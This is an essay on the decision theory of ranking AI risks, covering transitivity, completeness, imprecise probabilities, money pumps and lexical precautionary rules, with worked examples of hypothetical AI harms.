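Real AI risks differ in how much harm they do and in what kind of scale fits the harm. Money has a ratio scale, so a loss of $2 million is twice a loss of $1 million in any currency. Deaths have at least a ratio scale, and because a death toll is a count, they may have an absolute scale, on which even the unit is fixed. Lost self-government has an ordinal scale at best. Cancelling one election is a smaller loss than abolishing elections, but it is not a definite fraction of that loss, such as a third or a tenth.

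Hedden and Nebel discuss two quick ways to combine such scales. One is to keep only the order on every dimension, which throws away information about deaths and money and brings back Arrow's problem. The other is to give the ordinal dimensions artificial numbers, such as Borda scores, which count how many alternatives rank lower. Adding up Borda scores across all three of the official's criteria gives A, M and L three points each. If the official then adds N, a slightly less serious copy of A that ranks just below it on every criterion, A rises to 6 points, L to 5 and M to 4. A now comes first although the official has learned nothing new about it, which violates independence.

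A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya seems to rule out better methods. It applies when the dimensions fall into groups with ordinal, interval or ratio scales and scores can't be compared between groups. Hedden and Nebel prove a version that requires a complete and transitive ranking to be continuous, satisfy weak Pareto and independence, treat risks with equal scores on every dimension as ties, and stay the same under any permitted renumbering of a scale. Under these conditions, one group of dimensions determines the whole ranking, and the others can't even break ties.

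Their version leaves out absolute scales, so it may not cover deaths. But a short argument shows that an ordinal dimension causes the same trouble when combined with expected deaths:

1. Suppose some loss of self-government is at least as serious as 1,000 expected deaths.
2. An ordinal scale doesn't distinguish large steps from small ones, so renumbering can turn this loss into any other. The slightest loss must then also be at least as serious as 1,000 expected deaths.
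3. By continuity, no loss at all is at least as serious as 1,000 expected deaths, so those deaths count for nothing.
4. The only way to avoid this for every number of deaths is to say that no loss of self-government outweighs even a tiny fraction of an expected death. By continuity, such a loss then counts for nothing.

Hedden and Nebel reject the renumbering condition behind step 2. They argue that it treats a change of unit and a real change as the same. If the recorded lengths of several objects all double, the objects may be twice as long, or someone may have switched from inches to half inches. A ranking should ignore the change of unit, but a real change in length may affect it. They therefore replace numbers with the quantities themselves, such as 5 kilograms instead of 5. In this framework, many methods satisfy the other conditions without letting one dimension decide everything.

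The same distinction applies to self-government. An official might judge ten years without national elections in a country to be as serious as 20,000 deaths. This judgement concerns the actual loss, so renumbering a self-government scale doesn't change it. It also doesn't settle how serious smaller losses are. Hedden and Nebel seem right to separate numbers from what they measure, but they don't show how much of one kind of loss equals a given amount of another. They defend no particular method and suspect that none suits every concept, so the official must still judge each comparison on its merits.

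### From one catastrophe to many small harms

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argue that transitivity fails when several considerations matter. Their best-known cases are spectrum arguments, which move from one extreme to another in small steps.

Suppose the first outcome in a series is an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people. In the second, a thousand times as many people suffer something slightly less bad than death, such as permanent coma. Each later outcome harms each person a little less than the one before but affects a thousand times as many people. After enough steps, an enormous number of people each have a mild headache because a faulty app kept them up late. At every step the new outcome seems worse, because so many more people suffer almost as badly. If "worse than" is transitive, it follows that the headaches are worse than the million deaths, which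 most people find hard to believe.

About 8 billion people are alive, so a series that starts with a million victims can multiply them by a thousand only once before it runs out of people. An actual regulator will therefore never face the whole series, and the argument is mainly a test of principles. The series could run longer if it started with a single death or spread the harms over many generations.

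One reply is that not every step in the series makes things worse. Perhaps no number of headaches is as bad as a single death. A score for harm could have this feature if the total for headaches approached a ceiling below the score for a death. Some outcome in the series would then have to be at least as bad as the next one, even though a thousand times as many people suffer in the next. It is hard to say which outcome, because neighbouring harms are so alike. Several contributors to Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022) explore whether outcomes that can't be ranked in the usual ways help with such problems. If some neighbouring outcomes are unranked, the chain of ever-worse outcomes breaks without a sharp boundary.

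Another reply accepts that the headaches are worse. People can't picture a number with dozens of digits, so their sense that the headaches are trivial may be unreliable. Anyone who adds up harm with fixed positive weights must agree once there are enough headaches. This view is hard to reconcile with the conviction that a death is a different kind of loss from a headache, and a critic could say that this conviction doesn't come from a failure to imagine large numbers.

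Rachels and Temkin keep all the judgements and give up transitivity. On Temkin's account, different considerations matter in different comparisons. The number of people harmed matters most when comparing two similar harms, and severity matters most when comparing a death with a headache. A could then be worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, which cannot happen with "taller than". D'Ambrosio and Hedden call this a minority view, and Hedden and Nebel side with the orthodox view that "worse than" is transitive.

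Tversky's experiments give some reason to distrust the step-by-step judgements. His participants treated small differences as negligible although those differences added up. Tversky describes a car buyer who starts with a $2,089 model and accepts one modest extra after another until the price reaches $2,593, then realises that all the extras together aren't worth $504. The buyer probably gave each small price rise too little weight, which is a likelier explanation than that the value of cars runs in a circle. People may make the same mistake with small drops in severity along the spectrum. This doesn't refute Temkin, since someone who weighs every difference carefully might still judge each step worse, but it makes "one of the steps is wrong" a more plausible answer than it first appears.

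### The money pump

The standard practical argument for transitivity is that an agent with cyclic preferences can spend money and gain nothing. For example, an institute might have one team of specialists and want it to work on the most serious risk. The institute accepts the majority ranking, so A ≻ M, M ≻ L and L ≻ A. The team is working on L, and each reassignment costs $100,000. Since M is more serious than L, the institute pays to move the team to M. By the same reasoning, it then pays to move the team to A, and then back to L. It has spent $300,000, and the team is working on the same risk as before.

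The argument needs several premises:

- The institute will pay at least a small amount to move from any risk to one that it ranks higher.
- Its ranking doesn't change during the series, and the money spent doesn't affect it.
- It decides each move by its ranking of the options, without regard to past moves.
- Paying to return to the starting point is irrational, and the fault lies in the ranking.

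Foresight seems to defeat this simple pump. Suppose the institute knows that it will receive the three offers in order, and that refusing one ends the series. It foresees that once the team is on A, the institute will pay to move it to L. Moving from M to A would therefore lead to L, which ranks below M. So the institute stops at M, having paid once for an assignment it prefers to the original.

A more persistent series of offers catches even an institute that looks ahead. Let there be three reviews, whatever happens at the earlier ones. At each, the institute may pay to move the team one place round the circle, from L to M, from M to A, or from A to L. Working backwards:

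1. At the last review it will always move, because the next risk ranks above the current one.
2. At the second review, staying means finishing one place further round, and moving means finishing two places round. The institute prefers the second result, so it moves.
3. At the first review, staying on L means finishing on A, and moving means finishing on L. It ranks L above A, so it moves.

The institute pays three times and finishes on L, exactly where it began, even though it foresaw everything.

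An institute could protect its money by resolving at the start to move no more than once, or never to return to an assignment it had paid to leave. Nothing in the argument proves such a policy irrational. But the institute would then be declining moves to risks it calls more serious, so it would be following the policy rather than its cyclic ranking.

A public body rarely meets a trader who exploits it like this, and reassigning staff usually costs enough to make anyone stop and think. For such a body the larger danger is the order in which it makes comparisons. Tversky notes that if someone picks one candidate through a series of paired comparisons, intransitive preferences make the winner depend on the order of the pairs. The same applies to the institute's three risks when the winner of one comparison meets the remaining risk:

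| First comparison | Winner | Final comparison | Top risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or M | A | A or L | L |
| M or L | M | M or A | A |
| L or A | L | L or M | M |

Whoever chooses the order in which the three risks are compared can put any of them at the top without changing any judgement. Officials may also do this by accident, and they probably won't notice unless they compare the winner with a risk they have already eliminated.

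This is a good reason for a public body to check its rankings for cycles before acting on them. Finding a cycle doesn't show which comparison to change. The institute could break its cycle by reversing any of the three majority verdicts or by declaring a pair unranked. The second option raises the separate question of whether gaps in a ranking also expose an agent to loss.

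## Completeness and pairs of risks with no order

An institute that breaks a cycle by declaring two risks unranked keeps transitivity and gives up completeness. It may do this because the evidence leaves the probability of a risk so uncertain that either risk could rank higher. Or it may know every probability but have no common measure for the harms, as when one risk threatens lives and another threatens self-government. Research can narrow a range of probabilities, but data on how likely an event is can't show how many deaths are as bad as the end of elections.

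### Uncertain probabilities and the unanimity rule

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, built a formal theory on that distinction. He gives the decision-maker a set Π of probability distributions instead of just one. For harms, his rule becomes

X ≻ Y exactly when E_π(X) > E_π(Y) for every π in Π

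where E_π(X) is the expected harm of X under the distribution π. Under this unanimity rule, one risk is more serious than another only if it is more serious under every admissible probability, meaning every probability that the evidence leaves open.

This is the strict form of the rule that earlier ranked A below both M and L but did not rank M against L. M is more serious than L only if the chance of L is below 0.02%, and that chance could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%.

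Bewley derives the rule from standard axioms for expected utility by dropping completeness. The order is complete only if Π contains a single distribution. His theory still assumes that people can rank any two outcomes, and any two gambles with known odds, so every gap in the order comes from uncertain probabilities. He credits the mathematics to the economist Robert Aumann and to work in statistics by Smith, Williams and Walley.

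Unanimity is a demanding standard. M is more serious than L in only about the lowest 1% of L's range, but that is enough to prevent the official from ranking them. Ignoring that part of the range because it is small would be hard to justify, since its size depends on the scale used. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold step has the same length, it is 15% of the range. Choosing between the scales amounts to judging which parts of the range are more probable, and the official adopted a range because the evidence didn't support such judgements.

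Two risks can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges of expected deaths overlap. Suppose two attacks both require criminals to steal the same AI model, and the chance of a theft is somewhere between 1% and 10%. After a theft, the first attack has a 20% chance of killing a million people and the second has a 10% chance. The first attack has between 2,000 and 20,000 expected deaths, and the second between 1,000 and 10,000. The first has twice as many as the second whatever the chance of theft, so the unanimity rule ranks it higher. An official who recorded only the two ranges would miss this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens the set of distributions to a committee, each of whose members has a full set of probabilities. A separate range for each event doesn't show which probabilities belong to the same member.

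### The case for a single probability

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would always have one exact probability for any claim. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one right after the other, on the claim that an AI system will copy itself out of its developer's network this year. The first bet loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

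Anyone with a single probability will take at least one of the bets, because the first is favourable below 60% and the second is favourable above 40%. But if your probability is a range from 10% to 80%, each bet looks optional when it is offered, so you may turn down both, even though you knew from the start that taking both would leave you $5 better off. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that.

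A defender of ranges could adopt a rule that picks one number from the range, such as the midpoint. Elga objects that such a rule produces exact betting odds, and anyone with good grounds for refusing an exact probability has equally good grounds for refusing those. The midpoint also depends on the scale. For L it is 0.505% on a linear scale, or 505,000 expected deaths, and 0.1% on a logarithmic scale, or 100,000 expected deaths.

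Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with a range of probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of choices. This disagreement depends largely on whether earlier choices may constrain later ones, which is also the main dispute about money pumps.

Even if Elga is right, his argument wouldn't give a government a single ranking. He allows that the same evidence may permit several exact probabilities. One official could settle on 0.015% for L, which gives 15,000 expected deaths and puts M first. Another could settle on 0.5%, which gives 500,000 and puts L first. Each would have a complete order, but a list that left M and L unranked would describe the evidence better than either order.

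### The small-improvement argument

Knowing exact probabilities doesn't help compare harms that have no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that some philosophers call two things incommensurable if no cardinal scale covers both, while others use the term only if the two can't even be ranked. Completeness requires only a ranking, so only the second kind of incommensurability threatens it.

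Let G be a 0.1% chance that AI systems permanently replace one country's elected government without killing anyone, and suppose everyone agrees on that probability. Many people still could not say whether G is more serious than M, less serious or exactly as serious.

Let M⁻ be M after a safeguard has cut its chance from 2% to 1.9%. Andersson and Herlitz set out the small-improvement argument, the most influential argument for gaps of this kind. For these risks, its premises are:

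1. Neither M nor G is more serious than the other.
2. M is more serious than M⁻.
3. G is not more serious than M⁻.

If M and G were tied, anything less serious than M would also be less serious than G. M⁻ is less serious than M (premise 2), so G would be more serious than M⁻, which contradicts premise 3. M and G are therefore not tied, and neither ranks above the other (premise 1).

The argument also works with L in place of G. M⁻'s 19,000 expected deaths still lie inside L's range, so M and L are not tied, as the comparison with the slightly likelier M+ showed earlier. The premises then follow from the unanimity rule by arithmetic. With G, premise 2 is still safe because it follows from monotonicity, but premises 1 and 3 rest on judgement. They are more doubtful, because being unable to tell which of two risks is more serious is not the same as knowing that neither is.

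Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, give a case where similar premises are easy to accept. You can save your mother from a flood or your father from an avalanche, but not both. You then remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not avalanche victims. You would rather have the counselling than not, yet it doesn't convince you to save your father. If the two rescues had been exactly tied, even this small benefit would have had to break the tie.

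### Four explanations of the gap

Philosophers disagree about what the small-improvement argument reveals, and their explanations have different consequences for a ranking.

| Explanation | How M and G compare | What could close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | No comparison between them holds | Nothing |
| Parity | They stand in a fourth relation, "on a par" | Nothing, but they belong at a similar level |
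| Vagueness | "More serious" has no definite answer for this pair | A more exact definition of "serious" |
| Ignorance | One is more serious or they tie, but nobody knows which | Further inquiry, if anything |

The philosopher Joseph Raz defended incomparability. Andersson and Herlitz report that he thought refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. For example, someone willing to exchange time with a spouse for money lacks a certain kind of marriage. A citizen might likewise think that a people who would sell their self-government at some price don't fully value it. If Raz's explanation fits M and G, the ranking should leave the pair permanently unordered, and any score that orders them is wrong.

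Ruth Chang thinks such pairs can be compared. For M and G, her argument would shrink M's death toll a little at a time until M is a 2% chance of a single death. That is plainly less serious than G, so the two are comparable at that point. If a small change in the death toll can never make a comparable pair incomparable, then M at its full size must also be comparable with G. Since neither is more serious and they don't tie, Chang would conclude that they are on a par. Critics object that many small changes may together cross a boundary that no single change seems to cross, as with the spectrum from deaths to headaches.

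A list could record parity by placing M, M⁻ and G in one band, but the band would not be a tie, because M is more serious than M⁻. Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose account Andersson and Herlitz summarise, holds that two things are on a par when it is rational to prefer either one. On this account, two officials could rank M and G in opposite orders and both be reasonable, so their disagreement wouldn't show that either had made a mistake.

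John Broome attributes the lack of order to vagueness in "more serious than". Under Fishburn's measures, for example, M outranks A when the exponent k is above about 0.7, and A outranks M when k is lower. If the ordinary meaning of "serious" allows both k = ½ and k = 1, then "M is more serious than A" is neither definitely true nor definitely false. Each permissible k gives a complete order of the two, so a committee could settle the ranking by choosing a value for k.

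Broome also argued that vagueness rules out incomparability and parity. His argument depends on the collapsing principle, which implies that X is more serious than Y if it is false that Y is more serious than X but not false that X is more serious than Y. Many philosophers find this principle hard to accept.

Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness. She replies that a stipulation settles a vague question but not a hard comparison. Once people agree to call a man with 500 hairs bald, no question remains about whether he is bald. If a committee decreed that M counts as more serious than G, its members could still wonder how the two really compare. Chang calls this remaining question a "resolutional remainder".

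On the fourth explanation, M and G are ordered or tied, so completeness holds, but people don't know how they rank. A register should then mark the pair "unknown" and label any guess as a guess. Andersson and Herlitz doubt that ignorance explains the standard examples, because studying the options or consulting experts doesn't seem to help anyone decide whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the better artist. A defender of the ignorance view can reply that some facts can't be known.

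Vagueness seems the most plausible explanation for many gaps in official lists of AI risks, because agencies rarely specify how "serious" applies across deaths, money and political freedom. An agency that accepts this explanation should define "serious" more precisely before it commissions more research.

### What replaces a single score

Someone whose ranking of gambles satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms needs only one score for each outcome. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed what happens without completeness. If the ranking is reflexive, transitive and continuous and satisfies independence, then, under a technical restriction on the outcomes, there is a set U of scores such that

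X ≽ Y exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for X as for Y, for every u in U

This is a unanimity rule whose committee members differ in their values instead of their probabilities. Suppose an official judges a country's permanent loss of self-government to be as bad as r deaths, but can say only that r is between 10 million and 50 million. Each value of r gives one score, which counts every death as 1 and the loss of self-government as r. The table shows the expected scores at both ends of the range.

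| Risk | r = 10 million | r = 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| M | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| M⁻ | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| G | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| A | 5,000 | 5,000 |

At every value of r, A comes last and M ranks above M⁻. G has no order with M or M⁻, because it ranks below both when r is under 19 million and above both when r is over 20 million. The official's range of exchange rates therefore makes all three premises of the small-improvement argument true.

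Özgür Evren and Efe Ok studied such sets of scores for rankings in general, including those that don't involve gambles. Any partial order has such a set. The proof defines, for each risk Z, a score that gives X a 1 if X ≽ Z and a 0 otherwise.

- If X ≽ Y, then by transitivity X gets a 1 on every score on which Y does.
- If X does at least as well as Y on every score, consider the score defined by Y itself. Y gets a 1 on it by reflexivity, so X must too, which means X ≽ Y.

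A risk can have both an uncertain probability and an uncertain value. If the chance of G were between 0.02% and 0.2%, and r still between 10 million and 50 million, G's expected score could range from 2,000 to 100,000. Then even G and A would have no order. Adding members to the committee can remove the order between two risks, but it can't create an order where there was none.

A single score can preserve every ranking in a partial order, but it may also place X above Y when the order leaves them unranked. In 1962 Aumann gave conditions for such a score, a function u for which X ≻ Y implies u(X) > u(Y). Setting r at 30 million gives such a function. G then scores 30,000, and the order is G, M, M⁻, A. This keeps every ranking in the partial order, but it also places G above M, which the partial order does not. With r at 15 million, G would drop to third.

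An agency can safely use a one-way score of this kind to choose a single risk, because nothing outranks the top scorer in the underlying partial order. Publishing the full list of risks ranked by score is misleading unless the agency also publishes the range of r and the method of calculation, because readers otherwise can't tell which comparisons come from the partial order and which the score added.

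### Money pumps and rules that avoid them

The money pump in the previous section exploited cyclic preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses a similar device against incomplete preferences. Suppose a government runs a public service on an AI system whose only serious risk is M⁻. A supplier offers to replace it with an equally useful system whose only serious risk is L. If the government accepts, the supplier offers a third system, which carries M.

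The government may accept the first offer because M⁻ and L are unranked, and the second because L and M are unranked too. It then faces M when it could have kept M⁻, and the two exchanges have added 1,000 expected deaths for no benefit. Bales and colleagues describe a version in which the loss can repeat. In this case, the government would pay a small sum to move from M back to M⁻, which it clearly prefers, and the supplier could then start again.

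A gap in the ranking permits the government to make both exchanges, but it could refuse either one without acting against its ranking, whereas with a cyclic ranking it would prefer to make every exchange. Gustafsson's argument therefore needs the further premise that rational preferences do not even permit a sequence of choices with a worse result than another available sequence. It also assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on the options still open.

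Elliott Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) rejects this argument. It discusses whether advanced AI agents must behave as if they maximise expected utility, and denies that any theorem shows that agents who don't will adopt strategies worse than others available to them. Agents with gaps can protect themselves by never choosing an option they consider strictly worse than one they have already turned down. A government that followed this policy could exchange M⁻ for L, but it would then refuse M because it had already turned down M⁻.

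Bewley's solution is inertia, under which people leave the status quo only for something they prefer to it. A government with inertia would refuse the first offer, because it doesn't prefer L to M⁻.

| Rule | M⁻ for L? | L for M? | Possible final risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | May accept | May accept | M⁻, L or M |
| Remember rejected options | May accept | Refuses | M⁻ or L |
| Inertia | Refuses | Doesn't arise | M⁻ |
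| Set the chance of L at 0.015% | Accepts | Refuses | L |
| Set the chance of L at 0.5% | Refuses | Doesn't arise | M⁻ |

Every rule except the first avoids the loss, so avoiding it doesn't require completeness. The other rules have drawbacks too. Inertia favours whatever is already in place. If the government had started with L, it would have kept L, even though its ranking gives no reason to treat the two starting points differently. Bewley presents inertia as consistent with rationality but not required by it.

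Elga objects to rules that look back at earlier choices. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money and has a wide range of probabilities. Accepting the second of his two bets would have the same consequences for her whether or not she has already rejected the first. He concludes that rationality can't require her to accept it in one case and let her refuse it in the other. The same objection applies to Thornley's policy. A government that reached L from M⁻ must refuse M, while one that had always had L may accept it, although both face the same two systems.

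The objection has some force against the memory rule as a theory of perfect rationality, but it matters less to a public body, which has good reason to keep records and explain why it has reversed a decision. A more practical weakness is that one body may not know what another has turned down. If one ministry exchanged M⁻ for L and another later exchanged L for M, the country would suffer the loss even though neither ministry had broken the rule.

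### Opaque sweetening

Caspar Hare devised a puzzle about preference gaps and chance that Bales and colleagues discuss at length. In it, you have no preference between two items, and adding a dollar to either would not change that. A coin toss decided which item went in which of two opaque boxes, and you can see a dollar added to the right-hand box. The puzzle is whether you must take that box.

A government could face the same puzzle if it had to license one of two AI systems. It knows that one carries M and the other carries G, but it thinks each system is equally likely to be the one carrying M. The second system has a safeguard that cuts its risk by a twentieth, leaving M⁻ if the system carries M, or G⁻ (a 0.095% chance of the same loss of self-government) if it carries G.

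| System licensed | If the first system carries M | If the first system carries G |
|---|---|---|
| First, without safeguard | M | G |
| Second, with safeguard | G⁻ | M⁻ |

With r between 10 million and 50 million, G⁻ scores between 9,500 and 47,500. G⁻ and M therefore have no order, and neither do G and M⁻. Whichever way the truth turns out, the government wouldn't rank one system's risk above the other's.

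Hare leans towards prospectism, a theory that permits an option only if some coherent way of filling the gaps in the ranking gives that option the best expected score. At every value of r, the second system has 95% of the first system's expected harm, so prospectism forbids licensing the first and requires the safeguard. Hare adds that the dollar is a reason to take the right-hand box, and that you know of no reason to take the other.

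Bales and colleagues defend a principle called Competitiveness, which permits either system. Under this principle, an option is permissible if, in every possible state of the world, its result is no worse than that of any alternative.

Bales and colleagues also dispute Hare's claim about reasons. In their counterexample, your house has burned down and a charity offers you a choice of two boxes. One contains a voucher for a suit shop and the other a voucher for a casual clothes shop, depending on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the left box has the casual clothes voucher and both boxes also contain a suit. If it lands tails, the vouchers are swapped and there are no suits. The right box contains an extra dollar either way. You should clearly take the left box, because it gives you an even chance of getting casual clothes and a suit together, which you want far more than anything else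 on offer. Yet if you list the possible contents separately, only the dollar distinguishes the boxes, and it favours the right one. They conclude that reasons must concern whole outcomes, not the items within them.

This damages Hare's argument about reasons but not the case for the safeguard. Suppose the government faces this choice for 10,000 unrelated pairs of systems. Whether or not it takes the safeguard, about half of the systems it licenses will carry M and about half will carry G. If it always takes the safeguard, it can expect 5% fewer catastrophes of each kind than if it never does. If it never does, Competitiveness permits each decision taken separately, but there is about a 99% chance that the licensed systems carry more of both risks in total than the rejected ones. A body that makes many such decisions should therefore take the safeguard, even if a person facing a single choice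 might be free not to.

### Choosing without a complete order

Completeness requires a verdict on every pair, which means 276 verdicts for the 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues' experts rated. Most decisions need far fewer. Andersson and Herlitz describe the economist Amartya Sen's proposal that a rational choice need only be maximal, meaning that no alternative is better, rather than optimal, meaning at least as good as every alternative. For an institute that wants to study the most serious of M, A and L, no option is optimal, but M and L are both maximal, so the partial order eliminates A. Chang argues that being maximal isn't always enough to make a choice rational, so the institute may need further reasons for choosing between M and L.

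Projects can be ranked even when the risks they address have no order. In the earlier budget example, the project on M prevents 1,000 expected deaths and the project on L prevents between 1,000 and 100,000. The two projects tie at the lowest admissible probability, and the project on L does better at all the others, so the institute should fund it without waiting to learn which risk is more serious.

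In other cases the institute must send its only team to one of two unranked risks. One objection to incompleteness is that the institute's choice will then reveal an order, because it must rank the risk it chooses at least as high as the other. The encyclopedia entry on imprecise probabilities answers with the small-improvement test. Suppose the institute sends its team to L but would have been equally willing to send it to M. If that willingness came from a tie, the institute would have to choose M once the chance of M rose slightly, but if the two are unranked, it may still choose L. A single choice doesn't distinguish a tie from the lack of a ranking, but the two lead to different behaviour over a wider set of options.

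In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) accept that a decision-maker eventually needs a complete order for action, but they model it as the second of two relations. The first covers choices that the decision-maker can convince others are right. It follows the unanimity rule and may leave some pairs unranked. The second covers choices that others can't convince the decision-maker are wrong. It is complete, and in their model it compares options by their worst expected results, which would put L above M. They liken the first relation to criminal law, where a court convicts only if the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The second is closer to civil law, where the court has no obvious default and must find for one side or the other.

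An institute that sends its team to L has made a decision of the civil kind. It can defend the choice as reasonable, but another institute could defend sending its team to M equally well. If the first institute then published "L is more serious than M" as a finding, it would be presenting a choice it had to make as a comparison the evidence supports.

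## Rankings that put catastrophe first

An institute with one team and two unranked risks may want a rule that picks between them without an exchange rate. One proposal is to rank risks by their chance of catastrophe and to consult lesser harms only to break ties. Let c(X) be the chance that X ends in catastrophe and d(X) its expected lesser harm. Then

X ≽ Y exactly when c(X) > c(Y), or c(X) = c(Y) and d(X) ≥ d(Y)

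Suppose "catastrophe" means at least 10 million deaths from one event. Only L can cause that, so L comes first at every probability in its range. M and A both have zero chance of catastrophe, so expected deaths break the tie and put M above A. This completes the order that expected deaths alone left unfinished, without anyone having to say how many ordinary accidents are as bad as losing 100 million people. The rule also fits a common conviction that some losses differ in kind from others, since people can rebuild after an ordinary disaster but not after extinction.

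### Complete and transitive, but not Archimedean

The order is complete if every risk has a single value of c and of d, because any two risks can be compared by c, or by d if their values of c are equal. It is also transitive. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then c(X) ≥ c(Y) ≥ c(Z). If c(X) > c(Z), X ranks above Z. Otherwise, all three chances are equal and the risks are ranked by d, so X ≽ Z.

Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, notes that a rule that always puts catastrophe first satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity (the Archimedean condition). It violates continuity because it ranks even the tiniest chance of extinction as worse than a million certain deaths.

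Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains why giving catastrophe an infinitely bad score doesn't work. A doctor can cure a fatal disease with any of three medicines, whose chances of killing the patient are 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. If a death scores minus infinity, all three medicines have an expected score of minus infinity, so the doctor may choose any of them. Ranking by c compares the chances themselves, so it sensibly favors the third medicine.

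The rule can rank a tiny difference in the chance of catastrophe above millions of certain deaths. Suppose that only extinction counts as a catastrophe, and that a government must run a service on one of two AI systems. The first has a 100,001-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction and no other risk. The second has a 100,000-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction and will also certainly kill 9 million people. Under the rule, the first system's risk is more serious, and it would still be more serious if the second system were certain to kill any number of people short of everyone. Yet the extra one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 8 expected deaths. A defender could also count the future generations that extinction would prevent, which might raise that figure enormously. But weighing those lives against the 9 million requires the exchange rate that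 the rule was meant to avoid.

Lesser harms would also rarely affect the ranking, because two activities that could each contribute to a catastrophe will almost never have exactly equal chances of doing so. Where the evidence gives only ranges for those chances, the rule may not be able to rank the risks. Two loss-of-control risks with overlapping ranges would stay unranked, because putting catastrophe first removes the need for an exchange rate between harms but still requires evidence of how likely catastrophe is.

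Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that the true order of values looks like this. He reports that the rule's proponents defend it on practical grounds. They argue that probabilities and values may be too vague for ordinary expected-utility calculations, and that in the cases officials actually face, perhaps no available benefit is large enough to offset the catastrophe. He grants that someone using the rule might do better in practice than someone attempting a full cost–benefit analysis. That supports using the rule as a shortcut in particular decisions, but it is a poor reason to publish its order as a finding about how serious the risks are.

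### Ignoring small risks

The obvious fix is to ignore very small risks. Smith points out that many people would drive to a pharmacy to buy a friend headache tablets, although they know the drive could kill someone. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, examines two ways to build this tolerance into a rule about catastrophe.

One option is to ignore small differences in the chance of catastrophe. But several small differences can add up to one that counts, so the ranking can form a cycle, as it did under the earlier rule that ignored gaps of one percentage point. Stefánsson proves that, given a technical assumption about how far likelihoods can rise, ignoring small differences conflicts with transitivity for anyone who accepts even modest trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits.

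The alternative is to ignore any chance of catastrophe below a fixed threshold. This keeps the order transitive, but verdicts on individual products may conflict with the verdict on all of them together. If the threshold is 0.01% and each of eleven unrelated AI systems has a 0.001% chance of causing a catastrophe, a regulator who reviews them one at a time can approve all eleven. Their combined chance is about 0.011%, so a regulator who reviewed them together would reject them. Stefánsson observes that a planner could avoid the conflict only by assessing together every product that will ever need approval, which nobody can do.

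Smith instead proposes ignoring a risk if its outcome would be sufficiently abnormal, whatever its probability. This test seems hard to apply to AI systems because their record is too short for anyone to know what is normal.

### Peterson's theorems and Stewart's generalisation

Much of the formal work on putting catastrophe first concerns the precautionary principle. A well-known version, in the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration, forbids governments from delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible environmental damage merely because the science is uncertain. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that no version can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. He proved two theorems to show that the principle conflicts with other conditions on rational choice, including the requirement of a complete and transitive order.

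Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, derives the same conflicts from much weaker assumptions. He starts with a choice function, a rule that selects at least one acceptable option from each set of options. The choices need not come from any ranking, so he assumes neither completeness nor transitivity. The comparisons of likelihood may also be incomplete.

His first theorem says that two conditions are inconsistent:

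- **Precaution.** If one of two options is more likely to end in catastrophe, it is unacceptable. If both are equally likely to, both are acceptable.
- **Covariance.** Suppose an option is more likely to lead to outcome x than to outcome y, and only y is acceptable in a straight choice between those outcomes. Make a new option by swapping x and y wherever they occur. Only the new option is then acceptable in a choice between it and the old one.

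Two invented policies are enough for a proof. Their results depend on which of three situations arises.

| Situation | Chance | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| 2 | 60% | 10,000 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
| 3 | 39% | 1,000 deaths | 10,000 deaths |

Both policies have a 1% chance of catastrophe, so by precaution both are acceptable. But the new policy is the old one with its two lesser outcomes swapped, the old policy is more likely to kill 10,000 people than 1,000, and anyone would choose the smaller toll. By covariance only the new policy is acceptable. A choice function can't give both answers. (Stewart's own proof swaps two catastrophes of unequal severity, but his conditions cover lesser outcomes too.)

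Leaving pairs unranked does not avoid the theorem, because the proof never uses a ranking. Dropping the second half of the precaution condition does, and Stewart acknowledges that a supporter of precaution might do so by appealing to other considerations in a tie. The catastrophe-first ranking already does this, selecting the new policy because it has 4,500 expected lesser deaths against 6,390. The theorem is therefore a serious objection only to a principle that treats lesser harms as irrelevant even in a tie.

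Stewart's second theorem also opposes two conditions. The precaution condition is now weaker. It says that policy Y is unacceptable in a choice between X and Y if Y is more likely to end in catastrophe and:

1. each policy has exactly one catastrophic outcome, and neither of these is more choiceworthy than the other;
2. neither catastrophe is negligibly unlikely;
3. Y is sufficiently more likely to lead to its catastrophe than X is to lead to its own.

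The trade-off condition, which Stewart still calls Archimedean, says that there is at least one pair of policies X and Y for which Y is acceptable although:

1. X and Y have the same possible outcomes;
2. no outcome is negligibly unlikely under either policy;
3. exactly one outcome is catastrophic;
4. Y is sufficiently more likely than X to lead to it.

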